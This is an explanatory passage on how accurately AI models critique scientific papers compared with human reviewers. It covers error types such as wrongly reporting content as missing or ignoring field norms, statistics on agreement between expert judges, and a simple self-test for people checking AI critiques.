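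| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best-rated human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Each paper's lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth acting on. The models could make only five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. This limit may have helped the models by forcing them to leave out trivial points. The table doesn't give detection rates, because nobody knew all the flaws in these papers.

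Several AI reviewers also don't replace an equal number of human reviewers. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI models, about 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3 percent of pairs from two people. Together, the three models raised only 46 percent of the points the human reviewers raised.

Some of the models' mistakes are easy for anyone to catch. In 37 of the 260 comments about weaknesses, the scientists complained that a model had wrongly reported something as missing from the paper. One model wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it. A reader who has never studied air pollution could have found the correction by searching the paper.

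The largest group, with 54 comments, was about objections that ignored what is normal in a field. A model complained that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who judged this agreed that the information was missing, but explained that researchers at CERN keep such details within the collaboration and that nobody expects them in the paper. Searching the paper would not reveal this. An outsider would probably have found the complaint reasonable, and she might have rejected a paper that met its field's standards. (She might also think that the field's standards are too low, but then she is no longer checking the paper.)

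Specialists don't always agree about the criticisms either. Two scientists independently judged 908 of them and agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct. They judged most of the criticisms correct, however, so they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which works better on such lopsided data and came to 0.82. The two scientists agreed 60 percent of the time on how significant a criticism was.

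When most criticisms are correct, a high rate of agreement with scientists doesn't show that another AI system can identify the incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 88 percent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But the kappa value implies that the scientists called about 89 percent of the criticisms correct, so someone who approved every criticism unread would have agreed with them about as often.

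A checker can test whether she is able to judge objections to papers in her field by asking a colleague for 20 of them in random order, ten that describe real errors and ten that are plausible but false. She marks each one as right or wrong before she learns the answers. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only 2 percent of the time. If she gets 11, which is close to the average for guessing, she should take an AI reviewer's objections to someone who can judge them, even if she finds them all easy to follow.
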